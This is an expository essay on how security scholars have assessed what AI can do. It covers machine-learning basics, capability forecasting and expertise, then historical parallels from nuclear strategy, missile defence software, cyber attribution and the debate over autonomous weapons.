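# How well security scholars have judged what AI can do

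## Security scholars, machine learning and technical literacy

Security scholars are the academics and think-tank researchers who study war, deterrence and international power. Many have written about artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2010, but few had any training in the engineering behind it. Their arguments about AI and the balance of power rest on capability assumptions, or claims about what AI can or cannot do, and many of these have not lasted. Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, admitted in Baele and Bukhari's *Charting AI IR*, a set of short essays in the journal *International Studies Review*, that a year earlier he would have ended his paper sooner and with a different conclusion. Limited technical knowledge cannot fully explain why such claims fail, because the researchers who build these systems have often been surprised too.

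Payne's fellow essayists include Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University, Benjamin Jensen of Marine Corps University, Scott Cuomo of the US Marine Corps, and Eugenio Garcia, a Brazilian diplomat with a doctorate in international relations. Payne places his own work in a tradition of strategic studies that explains conflict through the decisions of people facing an adversary, which puts it close to political psychology. Seven contributors are too few to represent the profession, but security scholars usually enter the field through political science, history or international relations, sometimes by way of military service, and seldom through computer science. They publish in journals such as the *Journal of Strategic Studies* and the *Review of International Studies*, and in reports from policy institutes such as Harvard's Belfer Center.

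Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen complain that other security scholars have little evidence of how AI is used, so they reason from its supposed nature and tend to tell "bigger, faster, smarter, better" stories about it.

### Written rules and learned models

For most of the history of computing, programmers made a machine do something by writing down the steps. An early email filter might have binned every message that contained the words "lottery winner", and a spammer could get past it by misspelling "lottery". Machine learning replaces the list of rules with examples. Engineers give a program thousands of messages that people have already marked as junk or not, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its classifications match those marks. Nobody writes down what junk looks like, and the criteria the program has learned are hard to read from its numbers.

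Those internal numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. In a neural network, the design behind almost all current AI, they set the strength of the connections between simple units arranged in layers. Training runs an example through the network, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more examples, up to billions of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the many layers.

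The two kinds of software also fail differently. A rule-based system fails on cases its author did not foresee, while a learned system can fail when a new case differs from its training examples, and it is hard to predict which differences will cause errors.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by about ten percentage points, and deep learning, until then marginal in the field, became central to it. The competition was a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which researchers compare systems. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, every team trained on the same 1.2 million or so labelled photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored every entry on the same unseen pictures. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the system's five best guesses. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*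 (2019) gives the best error rate of the two earlier rounds as 25.8% and AlexNet's as 16.4%. The winning error had fallen to 6.7% by 2014, according to the organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A trained person gets about 5% wrong, and a network did better than that in 2015. The organisers ended the contest in 2017, when its scores no longer distinguished one good system from another.

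Specialists had not expected this. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, recalled that most vision and machine-learning researchers had largely abandoned this type of network before 2012.

The ImageNet winners were narrow AI, systems that engineers build for one bounded task, such as reading number plates at a car-park barrier. A strategist therefore needed further evidence before concluding that a network better than people at sorting photographs could also pick out a tank under camouflage netting. Large language models broke this pattern. Engineers train such a model to predict text, but people use the same model for many tasks that nobody separately built it to do, such as drafting letters, translating menus and repairing spreadsheet formulas.

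### Why scale made one model useful for many tasks

*Large Language Models and International Security*, a primer for diplomats by Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, illustrates the prediction task with the unfinished sentence "United Nations is an ___". The model calculates that "international organization" is the most likely continuation. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns each possible next token a probability $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. Training lowers the average of $-\ln p_\theta$ for the token that actually came next. The penalty for a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

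Training a model to continue text rewards many skills, because people write about nearly everything. A model continues a half-finished proof better if it has learned some algebra, and a bilingual contract better if it has learned some French. How many skills it acquires depends on how much varied text it is trained on, how many parameters it has to store the patterns, and how much computing power its developers can use to fit those parameters to the text. People in the field call increasing these three things scaling.

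In 2017 researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the network design used in nearly all large language models today. Earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare all the words with each other at once, however far apart they are. Because these calculations run in parallel, developers can spread them over very large numbers of chips, which made it practical to scale up the models.

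In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters that could take on a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Baele's *Charting AI IR* reports that it cost over $15 million to develop. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on a descendant of GPT-3. Three years later almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in daily life.

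The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and that efficiency, meaning the same performance for less computing, improves two- to sixfold a year. Together, these increase effective computing roughly ten- to thirtyfold a year. Since early 2025, though, developers have drawn more of their gains from further training after the main run and from letting a model work longer on each question. A reader who learned in 2020 that bigger models give better results, and had not followed the field since, would have missed this change.

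### How models work, what they can do, what they will do

Technical literacy here means understanding machine learning well enough to read its results and question claims about it. A capability judgement is an estimate of what AI systems can do now, how reliably they can do it, and what they will be able to do by a given date. People often confuse the two, and they also confuse estimates of current capabilities with forecasts.

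Someone can explain next-token prediction perfectly and still be badly wrong about what a model can do, because the training goal does not determine which skills the model learns. For example, language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, even though the models themselves had not changed. Researchers call sudden jumps of this sort emergent capabilities, and they disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. Anyone who wanted to know whether a model could add had to test it with a suitable prompt.

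Elicitation is the set of prompts, tools and settings that a tester uses to draw out what a model can do, and weak elicitation understates the model's abilities. One success proves that a capability exists, but a failure may only show that the tester used a poor prompt or an old model. This makes it much harder to support a claim that AI cannot do something than a claim that it can, and security scholars have made both kinds of claim.

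In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the language models tested in 18,574 papers, found through a database search, with the best model publicly available at the time, using a composite score from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper's models trailed by 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are a major version and a product tier apart. About half the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Among papers on reasoning models, which can spend extra computing on intermediate steps, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether that feature was on.

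The 10.45 figure needs some care because most papers do not give the date of their tests. Among the 746 that do, and whose models have a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, though those may be the more careful papers. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not rerun any test on a better model, so they cannot show that doing so would change a given finding. Their sample covers medicine, law, coding, education and science, but not security studies. The risk still applies to security scholars, because a strategist who looks up whether AI can diagnose patients or write software, and finds a recent journal article, may be reading about a model that developers had replaced before the experiment began.

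Scholars can also overestimate what AI can do. Developers may have trained a model on the questions in a benchmark, which inflates its score. Even without that problem, a high score can mislead. The safety report describes a study in which an AI agent's code worked but needed substantial human repair before anyone could use it in a real project. In another study it describes, experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up while it slowed them by 19%. Performance is also what the field calls "jagged", meaning that models do well on hard examination questions but poorly on some tasks that look easy.

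Another measure, the time horizon, is meant to be closer to real work. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. Using evidence up to December 2025, the safety report put the time horizon for software tasks at just over two hours, or about 25 minutes if the model had to succeed 80% of the time. These estimates go out of date quickly. By May 2026 the research organisation METR, which devised the measure, had estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons beyond that length.

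Forecasting is also difficult because it requires a judgment about which trend will hold, and people who know the subject well have estimated different trends. An 80% horizon of 30 minutes must double four times to reach eight hours, which would take 28 months at the seven-month doubling time in the safety report. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) put the recent doubling time for the same measure at 4.2 months, at which rate it would take just under 17 months.

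Specialists do not reliably pick the right trend either. Experts in a Forecasting Research Institute study gave even odds that by 2027 AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier. The experts' forecast was much too low, even though they knew how the models worked and roughly what they could do at the time.

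### Reading papers, talking to specialists, doing the work

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have named the levels of knowledge between reading about a field and belonging to it. According to *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the scale in their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) starts with "beer-mat knowledge", facts short enough to fit on a coaster, and moves up through popular science to primary source knowledge, which comes from reading the research literature. They hold that even primary source knowledge hardly counts as specialist expertise, because every field has rules that its members follow but cannot write down, and newcomers learn these only by spending time with members.

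Interactional expertise is the level above primary source knowledge. The abstracts on Cardiff University's *Publications* page define it as the ability to converse expertly about a practical skill without being able to practise it. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work. Contributory experts also have interactional expertise, but the reverse is not true. In machine learning, a scholar who has studied the GPT-3 paper has primary source knowledge. A scholar who has spent years talking with laboratory staff, and knows which published results they don't take seriously, has interactional expertise. The engineer who trains the models has contributory expertise.

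People who only read a field's papers miss useful information, some of it gossip, that is rarely published. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) lists some of the things gravitational-wave physicists considered when they judged a colleague's result: a history of failures, the psychological approach to the experiment, the style of presentation and inside information.

The Cardiff group used imitation games to test whether people can learn to talk like members of a group by spending time among them. In these games, a judge questions people and tries to spot the pretender. Colour-blind people passed as people with ordinary colour vision, having heard others talk about colour all their lives. People without perfect pitch could not pass as people who have it, since few had spent much time with such people. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after more than ten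 years among them, and he says he did so without working through the mathematics. That is encouraging for strategists who don't know calculus. But the games test conversation, not the ability to predict what a field will achieve in three years, and even the experts who do the research do not have a good record of such predictions.

Martin Weinel's study of Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, shows the harm that can come from relying on the literature alone. Mbeki read scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred public hospitals from using it to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. He treated a few maverick scientists as one side of a live dispute, when mainstream researchers accepted that the drug worked. Weinel puts the number of babies affected in the tens of thousands.

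Collins and his co-authors concede that they have never drawn a firm line between interactional and contributory expertise; peer reviewers, for example, seem to fall into both categories. A reviewer in American Scientist objected that the scheme works when a problem clearly belongs to one specialty, and less well when several compete over it. Several specialties have a claim on military AI. Engineers know the models, officers know how a unit behaves under fire, and historians know how slowly armies have absorbed earlier inventions.

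Collins and colleagues give a similar example. After the Chernobyl accident, British government scientists understood the physics of contaminated pasture in Cumbria but framed the problem badly. They treated it as a matter of isotopes, soil and vegetation, and left out what local farmers knew about keeping sheep there. Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen likewise argue that in their own field, social and institutional factors will shape how AI changes world politics more than the technology will. If they are right, a security scholar who misjudges a model could still predict its military effects better than an engineer who judges it perfectly.

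## 1945–2015: What earlier strategists knew about bombs, missile defence and cyber attack

The atomic bomb is the best-documented early case of strategists writing about a machine they could not build. Bernard Brodie, who had trained in international relations and taught at Yale, published a paper on the bomb's military implications in the autumn of 1945. He expanded it into two chapters of *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues. Brodie was not a physicist, and he relied on the Smyth Report, the US government's public account of the bomb project, as well as newspapers and public remarks by scientists who had worked on it.

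### Brodie and the atomic bomb

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. Brodie's case for it began with air defence. A defence that stops most ordinary bombs is a good one. On the best day of the campaign against German flying bombs, in August 1944, British defences brought down 97 of the 101 that approached, and London could withstand the four that got through. Brodie wrote that if those four had been atomic, the survivors would not have considered the defence a success.

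Brodie (1946) estimated that one to ten atomic bombs would wreck any city, and he saw no prospect of a defence that could stop every one. An attacker's own cities would therefore be at risk as long as the victim could strike back. In his second chapter, *Implications for Military Policy*, he concluded that no victory would be worth losing those cities, and that even a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack. He argued that the chief purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars rather than win them, and that the first step was to ensure that the United States could still retaliate after a surprise attack.

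Brodie relied on specialists for the physics, but he did not always accept the conclusions they drew from it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie answered that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. Oppenheimer had not stated that condition, and knowledge of physics could not settle whether it held.

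General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, argued that each bomb cost so much that nearly every one had to reach its target, which would require control of the air. Brodie calculated that if 20 bombs existed in August 1945, the $2 billion project had cost $100 million per bomb. But most of that money had gone into factories, and Oppenheimer expected later bombs to cost about $1 million. A country with 5,000 bombs that needed 500 to ruin its enemy could lose nine out of every ten and still have enough.

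Sometimes the specialists disagreed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, told a public meeting in 1945 that rival bombs were a problem for Americans' grandchildren, because other countries would struggle with the engineering. Almost all the project's scientists thought he was wrong. Brodie agreed with them and estimated that other powers would need five to ten years to start producing bombs in quantity. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

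Several of Brodie's other technical judgements were wrong. He thought uranium ore was plentiful, but he expected bombs to stay scarce for another fifteen or twenty years, so anyone using them would have to choose targets carefully. The United States had about 300 warheads in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. He also expected bombs to stay heavy, because he thought research would not much shrink the tamper, the massive casing whose inertia holds the explosive together long enough for the reaction to spread. The bombs of 1945 weighed more than four tonnes, but by 1961 the US Army had a warhead of about 23 kilograms.

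Brodie's worst error was about explosive power. The Hiroshima bomb had flattened everything within about a mile and a quarter. The radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the energy released, so Brodie calculated that flattening everything within ten miles would take some 600 times as much energy. He thought such an increase was conceivable in theory but unlikely ever to happen. In November 1952 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, which uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion. It released nearly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Physicists on the wartime project had studied fusion weapons since 1942, but in secret, so a civilian at Yale could not have learned about them from published sources. Brodie later moved to RAND, a California research institute that the Air Force largely funded. *Military Implications of Nuclear Weapon Developments*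 (Brodie 1953) returned to the same questions for the new weapons, asking whether existing aircraft could carry them, how much energy they would release and what each would cost.

The case for deterrence held despite all three errors, because it depended only on there being enough bombs to ruin a country and no reliable way to stop them. Lighter, stronger and more numerous bombs made retaliation more frightening. Brodie had already argued that if 2,000 bombs could destroy either side's economy, it would matter little that one side had 6,000. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014), a short appreciation on a specialist blog, acknowledges that he got some predictions wrong but ranks nobody above him for foresight about the nuclear future.

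That praise fits Brodie's main conclusion better than some of his others. He also held that nobody would waste atomic bombs on anything smaller than a city, and that any country that used them would use hundreds or thousands from the start. Both claims depended on bombs being scarce and on even the smallest being very powerful. Once armies had many small warheads, they could plan to use a few on a battlefield, and strategists had to ask whether such a war would stay small.

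### Wohlstetter's bombers and Kissinger's limited war

Brodie had called for a retaliatory force that could survive a surprise attack, and he suggested scattering it over many sites with underground storage. He had not worked out whether the existing American bombers would survive such an attack. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, took up that question in the early 1950s, after the Air Force asked RAND how to choose overseas bases.

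The study depended on figures from engineers and intelligence officers. They supplied the range of each aircraft with a given load, the cost of tankers and runways, the blast that a parked bomber could withstand, and estimates of how many bombs the Soviet Union could deliver and how accurately. A base near the Soviet Union saved fuel and tankers, so it looked cheap when measured by cost per bomber sent. But it was also within easy reach of Soviet bombers and would get little warning. Wohlstetter and his RAND colleagues therefore combined the figures to calculate the cost of each bomber that would survive an attack, take off, get through and hit its target.

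In an invented example, 60% of bombers that take off destroy a target, so a force of 400 looks able to destroy 240 targets. If a surprise attack leaves only one bomber in five able to fly, the same force destroys 48. The specialists had given good answers to narrower questions, so the Air Force could end up with a bad plan even if every engineering figure was right. The study, finished in 1954, recommended stationing the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling, and the Air Force moved a long way towards that arrangement.

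In a later RAND project, according to Brodie's *The Development of Nuclear Strategy*, an essay written three decades after his first, Wohlstetter's group found that the most cost-effective way to protect bombers was to put each in a concrete shelter set slightly below ground. The Air Force refused and compared the idea to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany had bypassed in 1940. Wohlstetter appealed to the public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", an article published early in 1959. The Air Force never built the shelters, and the argument about bombers became less urgent because the United States soon had missiles that it could put underground without controversy, and then missiles on submarines.

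Brodie accepted that the bombers had been vulnerable but did not agree that the balance was delicate. He thought leaders would not take monumental risks without a far stronger motive than Wohlstetter had described, and that an attack without a preceding crisis was close to impossible. Better engineering data could not have resolved this disagreement, because it was about how Soviet leaders would behave. Wohlstetter had changed how strategists measured a deterrent but had left open how likely anyone was to challenge it.

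Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, published *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* in 1957. According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the book's central point was that opponents would not believe a threat of all-out nuclear war because it carried so high a risk of catastrophe. Kissinger therefore proposed a smaller threat of limited nuclear wars, fought under understood rules with small, mobile units and weapons of up to 500 kilotons.

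That ceiling was about 33 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. By the cube-root rule that Brodie had used, one such weapon would flatten everything within roughly four miles, and towns in West Germany, the most likely battlefield, were closer together than that. NATO had rehearsed such a war in its 1955 exercise Carte Blanche. The umpires assumed 335 bombs, most of them on West German soil, and estimated that about 1.7 million Germans would die, not counting fallout. Kissinger's plan also assumed that dispersed troops could keep fighting amid such destruction and that commanders could tell during a battle whether the enemy was still keeping to the limits. Paul Nitze, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, and William Kaufmann of RAND attacked these points in reviews. Blast effects were public knowledge by then, and officers who had taken part in the exercises could have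 told Kissinger about the other problems.

Kissinger changed his mind, and by 1960 he was arguing for stronger conventional forces, partly because the Soviet arsenal had grown and partly because Western officers could not agree on how to keep a nuclear war limited. Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, points out that NATO still built limited nuclear war into its plans for defending Europe, although academic theorists never accepted the idea. NATO's plans are weak evidence for Kissinger's military assumptions, because NATO faced much larger Soviet conventional forces and needed some threat short of all-out war, whether or not anyone could keep a nuclear war limited.

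### Missile defence and the missing programmers

In the late 1960s, American plans for an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to shoot down incoming warheads challenged Brodie's premise that no defence could stop enough bombs. The dispute was unusually well informed. Brodie recalled intense passions but insisted that both sides had plenty of technical sophistication. His own objections showed that he had listened to physicists. He argued that the Soviet Union could harden its warheads against the X-rays from the American interceptors, put several warheads on each missile, make the warheads manoeuvre as they came down, or switch to cruise missiles that the system's radar could not handle.

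His list has no entry for software, although the system's computers would have had to tell real warheads from decoys, assign interceptors and launch them within minutes, with little chance for anyone to intervene. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, explains the omission in her book *Arguments that Count* (2013). Physicists had advised the US government since the Second World War, and they had accepted methods for quantifying doubts, such as how many decoys a missile could carry or how long a nuclear explosion would blind a radar. Programming was a young craft without such methods, and the term "software engineering" came into general use only after a NATO conference in 1968. Some programmers did campaign against the ABM in 1969, but without a recognised way to calculate the risk, they could offer little more than professional opinion.

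The case against missile defence was weaker than it could have been without the argument about unreliable software. A physicist's objection usually applies to a particular design, so supporters can answer it with a better radar or a different interceptor. Unreliable software threatens every design, because the system must work the first time, against an attack that nobody has seen.

David Parnas, a software engineer, argued in 1985 that the software for a shield against nuclear missiles could not be trusted to work. He had just resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to build one. Programmers could not know in advance how Soviet warheads and decoys would behave, so they would have to write the software around guesses, and no test could reproduce a full-scale attack. In most large programs, users find the remaining errors and engineers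 repair them over months or years, but the war would be over in less than an hour. Parnas added that engineers trust a bridge partly because a slightly heavier lorry strains it only slightly more, whereas one changed value can make a program follow a sequence of steps that nobody has tested.

Other computer specialists disagreed with him. The Eastport Study Group, which the programme had convened, reported later in 1985 that the software was feasible if designers let the parts of the system work largely independently instead of relying on tight central control. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that such a system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in war.

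How much this matters to a strategist depends on what the defence is for. A defence of cities has to be nearly perfect, as Brodie's flying-bomb example showed, and nobody could prove that software was nearly perfect when it had never faced a real attack, but a defence of missile silos can fail often and still save some of them. By 1969 most supporters of the ABM had conceded that it could not reliably protect cities and argued for protecting silos instead. Brodie thought even that was unnecessary. When he wrote his later essay, only about 23% of American strategic warheads were on land-based missiles. He expected two or three hundred of those missiles to survive a well-coordinated attack, along with seven or eight thousand warheads on submarines and bombers.

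The United States deployed its missile defence system at a single site in North Dakota, and agreements with the Soviet Union in 1972 ended plans for anything larger. Physicists and strategists had already made a sound case against the system without the programmers, so considering software would probably not have changed their conclusion. Software mattered more to Reagan's far more ambitious goal. It was one reason that officials were planning, by 1987, a first phase that would stop only part of a Soviet attack, along with cost and the immaturity of the proposed lasers. Many people in the earlier debate were technically literate, but knowing about warheads and radar did not help them understand how programs fail.

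### Cyber attack and the anonymous attacker

In 1946 some people worried that a country hit by atomic bombs might not know who had sent them. Brodie called this worry almost too preposterous to answer. He wrote that nobody attacks without serious prior hostility, and that with only two or three first-rank powers, the attacker would be obvious.

Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen recount in Baele and Bukhari's collection that early strategic and military scholars of cyber attack saw no obvious way to solve attribution, the problem of identifying an attacker. These scholars thought the difficulty was a major incentive to attack. They reasoned that an intruder could route an attack through hijacked computers in several countries, and the victim would see only the last of them. A victim who could not name the attacker could not threaten to retaliate, so deterrence would fail.

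An investigator with only an afternoon to trace a single intrusion may not be able to identify the attacker. But serious espionage campaigns last for months, and the people running them reuse software, servers and registration details, keep regular working hours and choose targets that suit a particular government. An attacker can forge any one of these clues, but forging all of them consistently is hard. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report tracing intrusions at 141 organisations to a unit of the Chinese army in Shanghai, and in May 2014 the United States indicted five of the unit's officers. That December the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures that had become public less than a month earlier.

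The investigators who traced cyber attacks could have corrected the scholars sooner, but much of their evidence was classified or belonged to private clients. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan helped bring it into strategic studies with "Attributing Cyber Attacks" (2015), which described attribution as a matter of degree that depends on the time, skill and political will a government devotes to it. Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen also write that technical attribution is often far more possible than the old maxims about online anonymity suggest, though it can take a lot of time and money. An attacker therefore has to weigh the chance of being identified along with other probabilities.

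This changed the strategic conclusion. If the chance of exposure rises with the effort a victim puts into investigating, the largest attacks are the hardest to hide, and Brodie's point that retaliation can deter without being certain applies to them. It applies less to small thefts and acts of sabotage, because the victim may not think a long investigation worthwhile, or may know the culprit and prefer to keep quiet.

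Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen cite the episode to support their view that social factors outweigh technical ones. Their better evidence is online information warfare, a danger few security experts saw until after Russia's campaign against the US political process in 2014–16. Security experts had taken attacks on computer networks as their model, but this danger grew out of commercial online services and the way people had come to use them, which an expert on network intrusions was not especially well placed to foresee.

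## 2007–2016: Robots, drones and autonomous weapons

When American forces invaded Iraq in 2003, they had almost no robots on the ground. By the end of 2008 they had about 12,000, according to Peter Singer's *Wired for War* (2009), which introduced many security scholars to the subject. Soldiers mostly used them to inspect and destroy roadside bombs, while pilots in the United States flew armed drones over Iraq and Afghanistan by satellite link. A human operator controlled nearly all of these machines from a distance. Scholars wanted to know what would happen once machines picked their own targets, and any answer depended on assumptions about how machines would pick them.

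### Arkin's governor and Sharkey's objections

In a 2007 report on research funded by the US Army, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each shot a robot was about to take. Programmers would write the laws of war and the orders for a mission as logical constraints. The governor would allow a shot only if at least one constraint required it and none forbade it, and would then look for the weapon and firing position likely to do the least harm to bystanders. One of Arkin's simulations drew on a 2006 incident in which an American drone found a large group of Taliban fighters in an Afghan cemetery and officers held fire because their rules protected cemeteries. The governor blocked the simulated strike for the same reason.

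Arkin thought such robots might obey the law better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until the target is certain, and it does not feel fear or anger. He cited an Army survey from Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield who had worked on neural networks for years, doubted that a robot could get the facts such rules need. The cemetery test illustrates his point, because the simulation supplied the facts that the people were fighters and the place was a cemetery. Sensors of the time could detect a warm, human-shaped object but could not tell a fighter from a farmer carrying a rifle. Sharkey added that the law gave programmers little to encode, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines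 a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant.

Arkin conceded that telling fighters from civilians was an unsolved problem, but he expected researchers to solve it. So he and Sharkey disagreed about a forecast, and the record since then is mixed. Image recognition improved greatly after the ImageNet result of 2012, so Sharkey's description of the sensors is out of date. But whether a man with a rifle is taking part in the fighting depends on what he is doing and why, and better image classification is not enough to determine that.

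Both men pictured a machine that followed written rules. In "Killer Robots" (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow considered a weapon that learned from experience. He argued that neither its programmers nor the commander who sent it could fairly be held responsible for a war crime they had no way of predicting. The idea of a learning weapon was therefore in the literature from the start, but Sparrow used it to ask who was to blame and did not discuss what kinds of mistakes such a weapon would make.

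### The Pentagon's directive and the Geneva talks

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued its own policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called it the first such policy by any country. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the directive and later became a prominent think-tank scholar of military AI. His guide to the revised directive, Scharre (2023), appeared less than two weeks after the revision took effect.

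The directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". It allowed commanders to use such weapons under human supervision to defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the targets were not human beings. They could also use autonomous systems non-lethally against equipment, for example to jam it. Weapons intended for any other use needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they were fielded.

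Above all, the policy required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not define those levels, and it did not require a person to approve each shot, although many officers thought it did. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel responsible for defences against drones who said in 2021 that the policy obliged him to keep a human in the decision cycle, and says he was wrong. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the Pentagon's 2023 revision changed the definition of an autonomous weapon only by dropping the word "human" before "operator".

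The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey co-founded in 2009, at first took the directive as a "stony rejection" of a ban. The committee's closer reading, *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found the policy more complicated than that. In April 2013 the committee joined Human Rights Watch and other groups in launching the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted governments to outlaw the weapons before any army had them. There was a precedent in the 1995 agreement to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, which no army had yet fielded. That ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. Arkin and Sharkey spoke on opposite sides at the first meeting. After two more years of informal talks, the members agreed in December 2016 to set up a formal group of government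 experts.

### In, on and out of the loop

*Losing Humanity* popularised a scheme that sorts weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only when a person orders it to, as with the Predator drone. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with the Phalanx guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch, as with Israel's Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, which flies to an area, searches for a radar signal and dives into the transmitter.

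The scheme has lasted partly because lawyers, officers and diplomats could use it without knowing anything about software. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new principles for choosing targets that still used it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story, reports that in them the Pentagon expects a move from systems with a "human in the loop" to ones in which AI initiates actions and people monitor it.

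The word "autonomous" caused more trouble, because an attack involves several decisions and engineers can automate any one of them. A weapon can choose the target. For example, a sentry gun on a border may detect and track an intruder but leave the shooting to a soldier. It can choose the method, as when a commander picks a bridge and the missile works out its own route and angle of approach. Or it can decide when to fire, as a mine does when stepped on. The Pentagon's definition covered weapons that both select and engage targets, but it is hard to say whether a Harpy selects its own target, because the crew chooses the area and the kind of target and the missile chooses the particular radar.

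Human Rights Watch wrote in 2013 that fully autonomous weapons, which would select and engage targets without human intervention, did not yet exist. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, treat the Harpy as an early example of a lethal autonomous weapon. British military doctrine of 2011 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand a commander's higher intent, a standard that nothing could meet. Christof Heyns, a UN investigator, proposed in 2013 to distinguish automatic machines, which work in structured settings, from autonomous ones, which work in open settings, but a battlefield can change from one to the other within an hour. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that people still could not agree on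 what the term meant.

### Programmed mistakes and learned mistakes

None of these definitions depends on whether people wrote the weapon's rules or the weapon learned them from examples. This matters because rules written by people can also cause fatal mistakes. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both of its crew. The battery's computer had mistaken the jet for a missile that homes in on radars. British investigators found that programmers had based the criteria for recognising such missiles on the many types in use worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide and trusted the computer.

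A human was there to make the decision, but that made little difference, which was already a warning about the loop scheme. Still, the investigators could identify the criterion that had failed, and engineers could narrow it. A neural network would have had no such criterion to identify. Engineers could have retrained it on pictures of descending jets, but that might have made it worse at judging some other aircraft.

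The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 suit the Patriot better than the network. After any change to a weapon's software, engineers had to rerun earlier tests to check that nothing had broken, which is called regression testing. They also had to look for changes in the "state transition matrix", a table of the states a program can be in and the events that move it between them. A simple weapon might have states for searching, tracking and firing. Retraining its image recogniser could change what it classifies as a tank without changing any entry in the table.

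The drafters also required realistic trials against adaptive opponents and an analysis of unanticipated behaviour, and these could catch some errors that a system learns in training. They were writing only weeks after the ImageNet result, so it would be unfair to expect them to have included tests for neural networks.

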